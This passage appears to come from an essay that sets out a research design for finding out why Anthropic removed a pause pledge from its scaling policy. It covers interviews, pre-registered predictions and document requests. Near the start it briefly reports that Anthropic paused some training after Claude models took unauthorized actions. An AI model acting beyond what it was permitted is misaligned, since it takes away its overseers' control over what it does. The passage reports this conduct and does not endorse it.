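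Anthropic's later conduct is weak evidence about its reasons in February. It paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), Amodei wrote on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

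These pauses may not contradict the claim that pausing alone is useless, though they seem to. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training before Anthropic disclosed its training pause, and holding back a release is a smaller step than halting development. Karnofsky had also written in February that a unilateral pause might be right in some circumstances. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after the November announcement, but that doesn't show what executives nine months earlier had expected a pause to cost.

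The public evidence does not favour one explanation over the rest. The argument about rivals has the best support in evidence from before the change, but it is also among the explanations most flattering to Anthropic. Commercial pressure is the least documented explanation, which could mean it mattered little or that people avoided writing about it.

### Designing the study

The researcher should first break the decision into steps, as Camacho Garland and colleagues advise. Karnofsky proposed a change, and staff drafted and discussed it. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then had to propose it formally. The board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives Anthropic's safety reports.

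Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that on February 19, five days before publication, the company set at least one goal of the public safety plan that accompanies version 3.0. Leaders had probably settled the main structure by then, so documents from before that date are more useful than drafts of the announcement.

Before the first interview, the researcher should turn the table of explanations into a dated list of predictions and deposit it somewhere she can't alter it. Otherwise she might hear about a revenue forecast and persuade herself that she had always considered it decisive. She should also note which findings would favor one explanation over another. A memo about competitors' plans would be likely whether the argument about rivals or commercial pressure explained the change, so finding one would do little to decide between them.

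The researcher should list the people to interview by role. The policy identifies the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the directors and the trustees. The list should also include the people who drafted version 3.0, tested models, worked on security, advised on government policy or forecast revenue. Karnofsky mentions getting private feedback on previews, so those who gave it belong on the list too. Each interviewee can then say who is missing.

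**The researcher should look for both dissenters and supporters.** Karnofsky writes that people at Anthropic discussed whether the new safety plan would be as powerful as the old commitments. The researcher could ask each interviewee to name the person who argued hardest against their position, then approach that person. The LessWrong commenter could pass an invitation to the employees who had said the policy bound them. The supporters should include some who did not help write version 3.0, since the people who wrote it have a reputation to defend.

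In both versions of the policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. That should make critics easier to recruit for interviews than at a lab without such a promise. The researcher should still ask interviewees what their confidentiality agreements cover before asking about drafts or board papers.

**Ask for the sequence before the reasons.** Anthropic's official reasons have been in the news since February, and an interviewee who starts with them may fit the rest of the story around them. The interviewer could begin with questions such as these:

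1. When did you first hear that someone wanted to remove the pledge, and from whom?
2. What did the first draft you saw say about pausing?
3. Who objected, and what changed afterwards?
4. When did you think the decision was final?

The interviewer should wait until then to ask what reasons people gave at each stage and how the interviewee knows. She should put all the rival explanations to everyone in the same words. She could finish by asking which reason would have been enough on its own. She should interview testers and security staff first and directors last.

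People interviewed after November 30 also know that Anthropic later paused a release without any pledge forcing it to. Supporters of the change may therefore remember being more confident in February than they were that the company would still pause when necessary. Asking about a particular meeting before the change may reduce this problem.

After each person has given an unaided account, the researcher should ask about dated documents: the earliest draft without the pledge, the comments on it, the paper that went to the board and any record of the trustees' advice. Test reports from early 2025 would help check the measurement explanation, and estimates of what a pause would cost would help check the commercial one. She should also request these from the company, since an employee who hands over a board paper could lose their job. If Anthropic provides only some of them, she should publish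 a list of what she requested and what she received.

The researcher should log refusals and unanswered invitations by role, along with any questions that interviewees would not answer. If everyone in finance declines, she should report that the study could not properly test whether commercial pressure influenced the decision, because saying she found no evidence of it would be misleading.

### What six interviews could settle

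Suppose the researcher interviews Karnofsky, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a director, a trustee, a tester and an employee who opposed the change. The researcher could probably establish when a draft first left out the pledge, whether the board considered a version that kept it and what reasons the directors heard. Several people witnessed these events, and dated records of most of the events should exist.

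The six interviews could also refute some strong claims. If the director remembers a slide estimating how much revenue Anthropic would lose in a pause, and the trustee has a copy, the claim that the cost never came up is false. If the tester can show that results were clear throughout 2025, the measurement explanation becomes much less plausible.

The order in which arguments appeared would be especially useful. Suppose Karnofsky's first memo, from February 2025, discusses only safeguards the company could not achieve, and the political argument first appears in a draft of the announcement a year later. Politics would then look like a reason Anthropic added for the public. If Karnofsky already argued in the first memo that regulation had become unlikely, his denial that this prompted the change would be harder to accept, though he could reply that he had known it for some time.

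Six interviews that don't include Amodei could not establish his motives. The interviewees could only report what he told them or guess from what he did. Interviewing him would add his own account, but he has defended the company in public and has a large financial interest in it, so a statement from him that money played no part should hardly change the researcher's mind.

Agreement among the others would also be limited evidence. Karnofsky and the Responsible Scaling Officer both helped bring about the change, and they may have discussed how to explain it. If they and the director all deny that commercial pressure mattered, their denials would be weaker evidence than a single dated forecast. Even if none of the six saw such a forecast, Amodei and the head of finance might have received one.

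The interviews could not show how many employees opposed the change, or whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge under a stricter government. They might reveal more than one reason for the decision. One director could have voted for version 3.0 because she thought it was useless for Anthropic to pause alone, and another because he feared losing customers. If each says their own reason would have been enough, the researcher should report both.
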